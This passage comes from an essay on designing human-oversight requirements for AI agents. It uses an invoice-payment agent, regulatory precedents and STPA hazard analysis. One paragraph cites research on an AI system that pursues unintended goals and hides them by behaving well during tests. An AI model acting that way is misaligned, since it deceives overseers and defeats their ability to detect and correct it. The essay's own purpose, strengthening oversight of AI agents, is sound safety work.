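| 5 | 95% | 80 | 5 |
| 6 | 99% | 81 | −9 |

The low-cost company chooses six minutes and the high-cost company four. Suppose the assessor then publishes guidance that makes the outcome easier to predict, so that the chance of acceptance is 95 per cent at four minutes and practically 100 per cent at five or more. The high-cost company stays at four minutes, and its chance of acceptance rises from 80 to 95 per cent. The low-cost company drops to five minutes and is almost sure to pass. Both comply more in Raskolnikov's sense, but neither reviews for longer, and the low-cost company reviews for less time. Clearer requirements make organisations more likely to meet them, but how useful that is depends on how good the requirements are.

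Raskolnikov argues that lawyers who face a new, vague legal test tend to settle on a shared reading of it, even without official guidance. Because their clients press for readings that cost less, the shared reading becomes more lenient over time unless the government steps in, either by clarifying the law or by repeating that it remains uncertain. If he is right, "effective" oversight could come to mean whatever a few consultancies have been approving for their clients.

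### Safe harbours and sure shipwrecks

A regulator can reduce the uncertainty of a vague standard by adding a fixed line, and it matters which side of the line the regulator describes. A safe harbour describes conduct that complies and leaves other conduct to the standard. *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025), from the University of Texas School of Law, presents the work of Susan Morse, a professor there. As a tax lawyer, she noticed that clients worked hard to fit within safe harbours when the law did not require it. If officials promise not to question lobbyists who spend up to $10 on food and drink for a public official, she expects the lobbyists to spend exactly $10.

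Morse (2016), in *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks*, calls the opposite of a safe harbor a "sure shipwreck." Such a provision describes conduct that counts as non-compliant and leaves other conduct to be judged under the standard. A disqualifying condition inside an adequacy standard is one example.

The two companies show why the incentives differ. A line at five minutes can change the original chances of acceptance in two ways. As a safe harbour, it guarantees acceptance for anyone who spends at least five minutes. As a sure shipwreck, it guarantees rejection for anyone who spends less, and the assessor still judges everyone else under the standard.

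| Requirement | Low-cost company chooses | High-cost company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard alone | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Standard with a safe harbour at 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Standard with a sure shipwreck below 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Fixed line at 5 minutes, with no standard | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The safe harbour moves both companies to five minutes. The high-cost company adds a minute because certainty is worth the expense, and the low-cost company drops its sixth minute because it adds no further protection. The sure shipwreck moves only the high-cost company. The low-cost company still has a reason to spend six minutes, since an assessor could find five inadequate.

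That reason no longer applies if the drafter publishes the list of failures without a standard behind it. Avoiding the listed failures is then enough to comply, so the list is also a safe harbour. The same would happen if assessors read no further than the list.

Misplacing the line also has different consequences for safe harbours and sure shipwrecks. A safe harbour at four minutes would draw the low-cost company down from six minutes to four and leave the high-cost company at four, so a safe harbour set too low can make oversight worse than it would be under the standard alone. A sure shipwreck below three minutes would change nothing here. But a sure shipwreck below six would leave the high-cost company with an expected loss, and the company would give up the agent even if its five-minute reviews were sound. An overcautious safe harbour at six minutes would not change either company's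 review time, because the high-cost company could ignore it and accept the risk of being judged under the standard.

Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, argues that even an optional safe harbour can harm people outside it, especially when an intermediary applies it. For example, American employers who check new staff against a federal database called E-Verify face no penalty if an employee later turns out to be ineligible to work. The law allows other proof, but some employers may refuse anyone the database does not confirm, including a person whose name was misspelled, because this is cheaper than learning to check other documents.

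In 2004, the Texas Education Agency told school districts that it would not flag them for an audit if special education students made up no more than 8.5 per cent of their pupils. The statewide share fell from 11.7 to 8.6 per cent over the next decade, according to the University of Texas School of Law, and the agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand. The figures alone don't prove that the policy caused the fall, but one would expect a share this close to 8.5 per cent if administrators were managing their numbers to avoid an audit.

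Customers, insurers and auditors could make a safe harbour for AI agents mandatory in practice. Suppose a regulator declares that human approval of every payment is a safe harbour. A large customer might then refuse suppliers that use any other method, even one that holds all payments for two days so that a reviewer can examine a well-chosen sample. That method might provide better oversight, but the customer's purchasing department would have to understand it before accepting it.

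### Proving a failure and proving adequacy

A single log entry can show that oversight has failed. If a payment became final at one in the morning and nobody was on duty between midnight and nine, the arrangement lets payments become final unexamined, however many days pass without a problem. Even a thousand well-reviewed payments cannot show that oversight is adequate, because adequacy is a claim about every situation the agent may meet, including ones that have not arisen yet.

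A list of failures has a practical advantage, because an assessor can stop after finding one failure. To confirm adequacy, an assessor must decide how much evidence is enough, and that evidence usually comes from a company that looked for evidence in its own favour.

However, a single observation can prove a failure only when the claim is that something happened or can happen. To prove that "nobody can stop the agent," an assessor has to check everybody's permissions, whereas one person with a working stop button disproves it. A drafter who wants one observation to be enough could instead write that the arrangement is unacceptable if the reviewer on duty presses stop and the agent continues for more than a minute.

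Failures that consist of a habit, such as a reviewer who "routinely approves without reading", are even harder to assess. A careful reviewer who examines 72 payments a day and skims one in twenty will leave three or four skimmed approvals in the log every day, so finding one is weak evidence of a habit. The assessor needs a limit that defines "routinely" and a sample large enough to tell a lapse from a habit, which removes much of the advantage of a list being easy to check.

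A condition that rejects an arrangement after a single observed failure may also be too strict. The agent makes 400 payments a day over 250 working days, or 100,000 a year. If a rare fault lets one in 50,000 escape review, about two will escape each year, and the condition will eventually reject every arrangement. It is better to base the condition on what the arrangement permits, such as a period with nobody on duty, than on a single failure. The assessor should also check that the observation is correct, because a badly set clock can make a daytime payment look like one made at midnight.

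### When each form fits

A list of failures is the better choice when an organisation has many similar agents, knows how their oversight can fail, and can find those failures in logs, rotas and permissions. It also suits assessors with little time or independence. An internal auditor can report that nobody was on duty at midnight without arguing with a senior manager about the meaning of "effective".

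A standard is better for the first agent of its kind, when nobody yet knows which failures to list, and for agents so different from one another that a list would rarely apply twice. It is also better when one safeguard can properly replace another. But it needs an assessor with the skill to judge the oversight arrangement and the authority to reject it.

To check whether a condition belongs in the list of failures, the drafter can try to describe a sound arrangement in which it is present. Take the condition "any payment can become final before a person has had an opportunity to examine it". A company might soundly let payments under €20 go out at night, up to a total of €200, so the drafter should narrow the condition to larger sums or leave the matter to the standard. It is much harder to describe a sound arrangement in which nobody can stop an agent that pays large sums.

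Most drafters will want both forms. Copyright law offers a precedent for combining them. Parchomovsky and Goldman (2007), in *Fair Use Harbors*, propose fixed minimum amounts of copying that would always count as fair use, because the general doctrine has become too unpredictable to rely on. Their safe harbours are non-exclusive, so someone who copies more can still argue that the use was fair. An oversight requirement can put fixed lines at the other end, where they mark what is certainly unacceptable. For the invoice agent it might read:

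1. Oversight must be effective in preventing or reversing wrong payments before the company loses the money.
2. Oversight is unacceptable, whatever its other merits, if any payment above €20 can become final before a person with the power to recall it has had an opportunity to examine it, or if the reviewer on duty cannot stop the agent.
3. The absence of the failures in clause 2 does not show that oversight is effective.
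4. The company must prove that it meets clause 1 and that the failures in clause 2 are absent. Missing records count against it.

The third clause stops the list from becoming a safe harbour, so the assessor can still object to 54 seconds per payment. The fourth clause deals with the lost log for March.

Using both a list and a standard takes more time than using a list alone, but it can take less than using a standard alone. If the list rules out the arrangements for 60 of the bank's 200 agents, writing both parts takes 440 hours, applying the list to all 200 takes 400, and judging the remaining 140 under the standard takes 2,800. That is 3,640 hours in total, compared with 4,040 for the standard alone. The saving depends on how many arrangements the list rules out, and it shrinks if the bank repairs those 60 and submits them again.

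The balance between a list of failures and a standard of adequacy can change as assessors learn. American tax officials needed ten years and three attempts to interpret "substantial business activities", a phrase that determines whether some companies escape a punitive tax when they move abroad. By Raskolnikov's account, they began with a test that weighed several factors, with examples and a safe harbour. They then removed the examples and the safe harbour, and later replaced the test with a fixed threshold of 25 per cent of the group's employees, pay, assets and income.

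An organisation could do the same on purpose by adding a condition each time an assessment under the standard uncovers a failure that is likely to recur. Kaplow is sceptical of waiting for cases, however, because everyone goes without guidance in the meantime and each case supplies only one piece of information. He thinks it may be more efficient to commission a study at the start.

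## How rules that define failed oversight have worked in other fields

American law defined some kinds of failed oversight long before AI agents existed. A public company may not call its financial controls effective if they have even one serious weakness. An accountant who owns shares in a company may not audit it, and directors can be liable if they never set up a way to learn about their company's main risks. Researchers and courts have had years to find out where these rules fall short. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a rule, but their successive drafts show how clauses about unacceptable control change as governments negotiate.

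### One material weakness

Internal control over financial reporting means the procedures that keep a company's accounts reliable, such as having one person enter a payment and another approve it. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the act requires the management of public companies to assess these controls every year and state whether they are effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion.

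"Effective" is an adequacy standard, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, attached a disqualifying condition to it. Under Item 308 of the SEC's disclosure rules, which FindLaw reproduces, management may not conclude that controls are effective if there is even one material weakness, however good the other procedures are. Auditors apply the same condition under *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees them.

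*Understanding and Remediating Material Weaknesses in Public Companies* (2025), from the accounting firm Moss Adams, describes a material weakness as a significant flaw that creates a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to investors. The SEC addressed the formal definition in amendments published in the Federal Register in June 2007. Under that definition, a material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a company's controls will not prevent or detect such an error in time.

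A company can therefore have a material weakness before any figure in its accounts is wrong, because the definition depends on which errors the controls would let through. The definition also covers small faults that are serious only in combination. For the invoice reviewer, a long log and a 54-second limit might each be harmless alone but serious together. Applying the definition takes more judgment than checking whether a rota is empty, though, because somebody has to decide which possibilities are "reasonable" and which errors are "material".

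Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, measured how often companies admit to such weaknesses. They studied companies that had restated their accounts (published a corrected version) and that had weak controls when they made the original errors. Only 32.4 per cent had reported a material weakness in the control reports that accompanied the incorrect accounts. The others had told investors that their controls were effective, usually with their auditors' agreement. The share that reported a weakness fell over time.

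This is a poor result, but the sample leaves out the rule's most likely successes: companies that found a weakness, fixed it and never published a wrong figure, so had nothing to restate. Rice and Weber caution that their findings may not apply to companies whose weaknesses did not lead to a restatement.

Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were larger, needed to raise money or paid their auditors more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if they had new managers or new auditors, perhaps because newcomers can blame their predecessors. A much smaller study, *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls*, compared 56 companies that reported weaknesses for 2004 only in an amended report with 344 that reported them in the original. The late reporters also tended to be larger and to pay their auditors a higher proportion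 of fees for non-audit work.

A later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu, published by the American Accounting Association, found that companies that had reported material weaknesses before announcing a restatement were more likely to face penalties than those that had not. According to Global Compliance News' *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015), the study covered 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010, of which 134, or about 20 per cent, had reported weaknesses beforehand. The researchers' explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they were unaware of it.

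An oversight requirement for agents could easily create the same incentive. Suppose the invoice company must switch off its agent as soon as the company reports that nobody is on duty at midnight, but faces no consequences for staying silent unless a bad payment comes to light. The manager responsible for the agent then has a good reason not to check the rota. A better requirement would let a company that reports a failure keep its agent running under a low payment limit while it fixes the problem, and would treat concealment more severely than the failure itself.

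The 32.4 per cent figure also suggests that a clean self-assessment may be weak evidence of adequate oversight. Suppose 100 of 1,000 oversight arrangements have a disqualifying failure, and companies report 32 of them. If there are no false reports of failure, 968 arrangements have clean reports, and 68 of those have a failure. A customer who reads a clean report should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of a failure from 10 per cent to 7 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify skipping an inspection. The true reporting rate for AI agents could be higher or lower.

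### Relationships that disqualify an auditor

The findings about fees are also relevant to a separate rule about who may audit a company. Rule 2-01 of the SEC's Regulation S-X combines a general standard with a list of disqualifying relationships. Under the standard, accountants are not independent if they cannot judge everything in the audit objectively and impartially, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that they cannot. The list includes investing directly in the client, accepting a fee that depends on a result, and keeping books that the accountant will later audit.

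The list is explicitly not exhaustive, so an accountant who avoids everything on it can still fail the general standard. The third clause of the model requirement for the invoice agent works the same way.

The ban on direct investment has no minimum, so one share in the client disqualifies a partner who works on the audit, although one share would hardly influence anybody. The ban therefore excludes some honest accountants, but they can sell the share, and an inspector can apply the ban without guessing at anyone's motives. A drafter can accept a condition that is too strict in this way when the remedy is easy.

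Some of the bans on services leave more to judgement. A firm may keep a client's books, for example, if it is reasonable to conclude that its own audit will not cover the results. For relationships outside the list, the SEC looks first at whether they:

- give the accountant and the client a mutual or conflicting interest;
- put accountants in the position of auditing their own work;
- have the accountant act as the client's manager or employee;
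- make the accountant an advocate for the client.

These reasons help an assessor with a relationship that nobody thought to list, which a bare list could not do.

There is little evidence on how well the rule works. Researchers can't count the forbidden jobs that accountants turn down, so the number of conflicts prevented is unknown. The fee studies suggest that a list can leave some sources of influence in place. The rule allows some kinds of work besides the audit, and companies that bought more of this work were less likely to report their weaknesses. Rice and Weber regard this as consistent with fees affecting the incentives to detect and disclose problems. It doesn't prove that the fees caused the underreporting, since companies that buy a lot of advice may differ in other ways. But if the fees did cause it, the general standard did not prevent a problem that the list allowed.

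The list applies fairly directly to agents. A reviewer who gets a bonus for prompt payment has a conflicting interest, and the engineer who configured the agent would be checking their own work. The agent's supplier might be a poor assessor for both reasons. A drafter could disqualify all three by name, state the reasons, and let the standard cover other relationships. An assessor can check for the first two using the pay scheme and a record of who changed the agent's settings, without deciding whether the reviewer is actually biased.

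In a small organisation where only one employee understands the agent, a ban on reviewing one's own work may leave a reviewer who is independent but knows too little to object to anything. The organisation could hire an outside reviewer for the largest payments, or accept that it cannot yet oversee the agent properly.

### Directors who set up nothing

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a far more lenient rule for boards of directors, from a 1996 decision about the healthcare company Caremark. Mondaq's *MA Watch Caremark Unfrozen Delaware Supreme Court Revisits Oversight Claims* explains that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company, including by having a reasonable system to monitor its central compliance risks.

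In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can be liable for two kinds of oversight failure. The first is utterly failing to set up any reporting system or controls. The second, as the law firm Skadden (2019) describes it, is having such a system but consciously failing to monitor or oversee it. AmSouth, the bank in the case, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees had not reported suspicious transactions. The claim against its directors still failed, because they had a reporting system and the shareholders could not point to warnings that the board had ignored.

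The courts are this lenient partly because directors found liable are penalized personally. Shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith and so were disloyal to the company, which is much harder than showing that they did the job badly. In the 1996 decision, Chancellor William Allen reasoned that a demanding test of liability probably benefits shareholders, because it makes qualified people more willing to serve on boards and still encourages them to act in good faith. The courts also try not to judge by hindsight, since almost any monitoring system looks inadequate after a disaster it failed to prevent. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Delaware Supreme Court clarifies the standards for director oversight liability* quotes the court's description of the test as "tough", with an "onerous pleading burden" for the shareholder.

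*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was a rare case in which the claim survived. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had laid off much of its workforce after a listeria outbreak. According to JD Supra, the lower court dismissed the claim because it concerned whether the board's reporting system was effective, not whether one existed. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision. Before the outbreak, the directors had no food safety committee, no regular process for managers to report to them about food safety, and no schedule for discussing it. Managers had received test reports of listeria in some plants.

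Managers had regularly told the board about operations, and Blue Bell had nominally complied with federal food safety regulations. Gibson Dunn (2019), another law firm, explains that neither fact showed that the board itself had a system for monitoring food safety. The ruling allowed the shareholder to gather evidence but did not find the directors liable.

A drafter could turn the three things missing at Blue Bell into conditions for an agent. Oversight of the invoice agent would be unacceptable if nobody had the job of watching for wrong payments, if no regular report covered them, or if the managers responsible had no fixed dates for discussing them. An assessor could check all this in an hour from job descriptions and minutes. The court's treatment of Blue Bell's defence is also worth copying. Applied to the invoice agent, it would mean that a weekly count of invoices processed would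 not count as a report on wrong payments, and a general security certificate would not show that anyone oversees the agent.

But only arrangements with almost no real oversight fail these conditions. The Supreme Court repeated that directors have "great discretion" over the design of their systems, and Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) sees no "sea change" in the decision. A committee that meets every quarter and learns very little would probably be enough if its members were sincerely trying, and so would a reviewer with 54 seconds per invoice. The main criticism of the Caremark rule as a model for oversight is that it tests whether a board tried, while the people at risk from the product need to know whether the effort worked.

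The second way of failing has the further weakness that it applies only to people who know something is wrong. A manager who has never measured how many bad payments the reviewer misses cannot consciously ignore that number. Like the penalties for companies that had reported their weaknesses, this can reward people for not finding out. An oversight requirement can avoid this by making ignorance a failure in itself. For instance, the arrangement could be unacceptable if nobody has tested in the past six months what share of known errors the reviewer catches.

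There is also less reason to be so lenient with agents. A Delaware court decides whether individuals should pay for something that has already gone wrong. An organisation applying an oversight requirement usually decides only whether an agent can run now or must wait for better oversight. A mistaken rejection delays the agent's use, and hindsight can't bias an assessor who examines the oversight before any accident.

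### Unacceptable control over weapons

In September 2026, a United Nations expert group defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Some participants want to start with what is plainly unacceptable. At a preparatory meeting that month, Austria called for a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used the same word in the title of its paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

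The expert group's drafts on lethal autonomous weapons moved the other way, from a prohibition to a recommendation. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft included a ban on weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), drops the ban and states instead that such judgement and control "is needed" and that states "should" ensure it through an open list of measures. Both drafts call for the same kind of control, but a state could disregard the later one without breaking a prohibition.

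The December draft kept several prohibitions, and in August 2026 the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to a later draft. The clauses vary widely in how much they leave to judgement.

| Clause | Where it appears | What somebody must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | How well anyone can predict the effects, and how far the law requires users to limit them |
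| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Almost everything |
| No significant change to the mission's parameters by the system without human intervention | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Which changes are significant |
| No weapon that the presence, proximity or contact of a person triggers | ICRC proposal, August 2026 | Little beyond how the weapon detects its targets |
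| Use only against military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships | ICRC proposal, August 2026 | Which objects are military by nature |

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law, because they might strike civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also notes that some targets change status. An army may use a civilian bus to carry soldiers and then return it to civilian use before the weapon strikes, whereas a tank remains a military object.

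The bus problem arises whenever an agent acts on an earlier approval, because the facts may have changed since. For example, a fraudster may have changed a supplier's bank details after the supplier list was approved. The amount of an approved payment is easier to hold constant, so a condition based on it is safer.

The definition can also leave out weapons that need only nominal human input after activation. A July 2024 draft covered these weapons. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by Article 36, a group that campaigns against weapons without meaningful human control, supported this wording as a protection against loopholes and bad-faith readings. The December 2025 draft omits it, so a government could argue that a weapon is not autonomous because a soldier intervenes by pressing a button whenever the computer prompts them. The recruiters who rejected red-rated candidates with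 a click could likewise have argued that they were intervening.

Another problem with the definition adopted in September is that it covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", as Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In a network, one sensor may find a target today and another tomorrow, so it may not be possible to say in advance which components make up the weapon. The same problem arises when AI agents call on other agents. An oversight requirement can avoid some of it by attaching its conditions to the action, such as a payment leaving the company's account, regardless of which component triggered it.

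Positive requirements were no safer from deletion than bans. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (January 2026) objected that the experts had removed a requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. By July, those qualities were back in the draft, now applied to the weapon's operation and functioning. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, but Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs.

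The states then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Løvold (2026) describes the last night of the meeting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

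JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

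There is no treaty, so nobody can yet say what such prohibitions would catch. The lack of a treaty doesn't show that most governments dislike them, because under the convention's consensus rule one state can block the rest. The talks are better evidence of why a standard attracts agreement. Russia told the September meeting that human control was important and that each state should choose its own forms and methods. In a separate United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the report's references to control and human judgement to create no new legal standards. Both governments could accept the words because they expected to decide for themselves what the words required.

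A drafter inside a company may meet the same response. The team that runs the invoice agent will readily agree to "appropriate human control" but object to a clause that bans unattended payments at midnight. The objection is worth investigating, because the clause may forbid a sound arrangement, or the team may have no reviewer at night. If the team can veto the clause without explaining which, the company will probably adopt only the vague requirement and have no one reviewing payments at night.

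## Finding the failure conditions by hazard analysis

The three things missing from Blue Bell's board became known only after a listeria outbreak. A company about to deploy a new AI agent has no such history, so the people writing its oversight requirement will probably meet and list whatever worries them. They are likely to think of a missing stop button and an untrained reviewer, but may overlook a reviewer who stops the agent halfway through a batch of payments, causing it to repeat the completed ones when it restarts.

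System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more orderly way to find such failures. Analysts go through the commands that can be given in a system and work out how each command, or its absence, could lead to harm. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the approach after concluding that older techniques no longer suited the systems engineers were building. Leveson (2011) explains in *Engineering a Safer World* that most of those techniques are based on the assumption that accidents happen because a component fails.

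Software mostly contributes to accidents by giving a harmful command or by failing to give a necessary one, according to *Modeling and Hazard Analysis Using Stpa* (Ishimatsu, 2010). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded, sensors on them produced false signals. The software interpreted these as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no part had broken. Oversight can fail in the same way, even when the reviewer follows the procedure, the agent follows its instructions and the payment system works.

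### Losses and hazards

Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. The first step begins with losses. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, and its description should not mention a cause such as human error. For the invoice company, two will do:

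- L1: The company loses money.
- L2: A supplier stops delivering because the company has not paid.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from losses because designers control only part of what happens. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Similarly, the invoice company cannot make a stranger return its money, but it can control whether a payment becomes final. Its hazards might be:

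- H1: A wrong payment has become final (leads to L1).
- H2: The agent is making payments from false data (leads to L1).
- H3: A correct payment is overdue (leads to L2).

A wrong payment here is one the company does not owe, or one sent in the wrong amount or to the wrong account. Because the definition of a hazard assumes unfavorable surrounding conditions, the company cannot take H1 off the list by pointing out that suppliers usually return money paid in error. The definition also makes a €5 mistake a hazard, so the analysts still have to rank findings by the size of the possible loss.

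Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep the list to about seven to ten hazards and to leave out causes, such as a distracted operator. They also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the list has to define what unsafe means. "Oversight is ineffective" would be useless as a hazard for the same reason.

The analyst turns a hazard into a constraint by inverting it. H1 becomes "a wrong payment must not become final". A second constraint covers failure of the first: "if a wrong payment leaves the account, somebody must detect it and recall it within the hour". Neither constraint prescribes a solution, such as a second reviewer, so the company is free to find a better one.

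### The control loop

In the second step, analysts draw the system as a set of loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands, called control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback about what the process is doing. Suppose the invoice company now requires the reviewer to approve each payment above €5,000, while smaller payments are sent automatically unless the reviewer holds them.

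At the top of the diagram is a finance manager, who sets the reviewer's hours and the €5,000 limit. Below the manager is the reviewer, with three control actions:

- Approve: release a payment above €5,000.
- Hold: block a payment before it leaves or recall it within the hour, and keep it back until the reviewer releases it.
- Stop the agent: prevent it from making any payments until somebody restarts it.

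The agent is below the reviewer. It reads invoices and instructs the payment system to pay them. The payment system is at the bottom and moves the money. Feedback goes up the diagram. The payment system reports to the agent which payments have left, the agent shows the reviewer a queue with a short summary of each payment, and the reviewer sends the manager a weekly count.

Drawing the diagram can expose a fault before any further analysis. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers who don't get the feedback they need to choose an action, and feedback that goes to people who can't act on it. The invoice company has both problems. Its reviewer learns about payments only from the agent's summaries, and suppliers who are paid twice tell the purchasing department, which cannot hold payments.

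A line in the diagram marked with a command, such as "stop the agent", means only that somebody has provided a way to send that command. The later steps cover whether the command arrives and whether the agent then obeys it.

### The reviewer's picture of the process

A human reviewer is a controller in STPA, just as software can be. Every controller acts on a process model, which represents the state of the thing it controls. The invoice reviewer's process model includes beliefs about who owns an account, whether the company has already paid an invoice, what the agent has checked and how much time is left for a recall, and any of these beliefs can be wrong.

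Suppose the agent used to check each account number against the supplier register, but since its last update it has checked only the supplier's name. The reviewer does not know this and approves a payment to a fraudster's account. If the reviewer carefully checked everything except the account number, believing the agent had already checked it, more care would not have helped.

Leveson and Thomas describe a similar mistake during an aircraft landing in Moscow in 2012. The touchdown was so soft that switches in the wheels did not register it, and the system that reverses the engines' thrust did not deploy. The pilots expected it to deploy as usual, so they applied high power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

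Analysts can also use the process model to find missing feedback. For each of the reviewer's responsibilities, they ask what the reviewer must know and where that knowledge would come from. To hold a duplicate payment, for example, the reviewer must know whether the company has already paid the invoice, so the screen has to show the payment history. The handbook describes a flight simulator in Graz where pilots kept breaking the pedals. The simulator did not reproduce the small dip that pilots feel when a real aircraft stops, so they braked harder and longer than necessary. The best solution was for the university to supply the missing feedback rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

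With an AI system, the reviewer can also be wrong about what the system is trying to do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes six mistaken beliefs a human controller may have about the system. In three of them, the system's goals differ from the intended ones, and in one of those three the system hides the difference by behaving well during tests. In the other three, the controller underestimates the system's capabilities, overestimates them, or does not notice that conditions have changed since the system was trained. A requirement to give reviewers "adequate training" would cover these mistakes only if somebody updated the training as the agent changed.

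### Unsafe control actions

The third step produces the raw material for a list of failures. For each control action, the analyst considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard:

- The controller does not give it.
- The controller gives it.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

Whether a control action is unsafe depends on the context. Approving a payment is right for some invoices and wrong for others, so each entry has to state the circumstances as well as the action. The analyst also records which hazard would result. The table lists these entries for the invoice reviewer.

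| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The reviewer does not approve a correct payment by its due date (H3). | The reviewer approves a payment to an account that does not belong to the supplier (H1). | The reviewer approves a payment before anyone has checked whether the goods arrived, and they never do (H1). | A standing approval for a supplier stays in force after a fraudster changes the supplier's bank details (H1). |
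| Hold | The reviewer does not hold a duplicate payment (H1). | The reviewer holds a correct payment on the day it is due (H3). | The reviewer tries to recall a wrong payment more than an hour after it left (H1). | The reviewer releases a payment before the supplier has confirmed a new account, which turns out to be false (H1), or leaves a correct payment on hold past its due date (H3). |
| Stop the agent | The reviewer does not stop an agent that is paying from a corrupted supplier list (H2). | The reviewer stops a working agent halfway through a batch, and it repeats payments when it restarts (H1). | The reviewer stops the agent only after it has paid a whole batch from a corrupted list (H2). | The reviewer restarts the agent before anyone has corrected the list (H2), or leaves it stopped after the correction while payments fall due (H3). |

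Some of these 14 entries would probably come up in any meeting about bad oversight. Those in the last column are less obvious. A single approval has no duration, so an analyst might leave that cell empty. Trying to fill it leads the analyst to the standing approval, which many companies would grant to a trusted supplier to save time. Similarly, a checklist that covered only whether a stop button exists would miss a premature restart.

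Four entries lead to H3, the overdue payment, and they describe a reviewer who blocks or delays correct payments. They belong in the analysis because, if the reviewer often holds correct payments, the manager may start to overrule the holds, including the justified ones. A drafter should still hesitate to make every overdue payment a disqualifying condition, since occasional delays are a normal result of checking.

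Inverting an unsafe control action gives a constraint on the controller, just as inverting a hazard gives one on the whole system.

| Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The reviewer approves a payment to an account that does not belong to the supplier. | The reviewer must not approve a payment until the supplier has confirmed the account. |
| The reviewer tries to recall a wrong payment more than an hour after it left. | The reviewer must hold any wrong payment within an hour of its leaving. |
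| The reviewer restarts the agent before anyone has corrected the supplier list. | Nobody may restart the agent until somebody has found and corrected the fault that led to the stop. |

The constraint on restarting is almost ready for use, because an assessor could check it by comparing the time of each restart with the record of repairs. The drafter would mainly have to settle the legal wording. The constraint on late recalls needs more work. No reviewer catches every wrong payment, so a company could comply with it literally only by switching off its agent. To find out what the company can reasonably prevent, the analysts have to ask why a recall would come too late.

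### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, analysts look for the causes. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, use four questions, which they take from later work by Thomas, to search each part of the control loop. For a wrong payment that becomes final, the answers might be:

- The reviewer has correct information but makes the wrong decision. The reviewer notices a new account number and lets the payment go, because the manager complained about late payments last week.
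- The feedback is wrong, late or missing. The summary reads "supplier verified" when the agent has checked only the name, or the payment leaves at midnight and the reviewer first sees it at nine.
- The reviewer gives the right command, but it does not arrive. The reviewer presses "hold" while the connection to the payment system is down.
- The command arrives, but the process does not respond as expected. The payment system accepts the hold but applies it only to payments that have not yet left.

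The reviewer does everything right in the last two cases, so neither appears in the table of unsafe control actions. A stop button that does not work is missing from the table for the same reason. A drafter who skipped the fourth step could therefore write a long and careful list that omits the broken stop button, even though most people would name that failure first.

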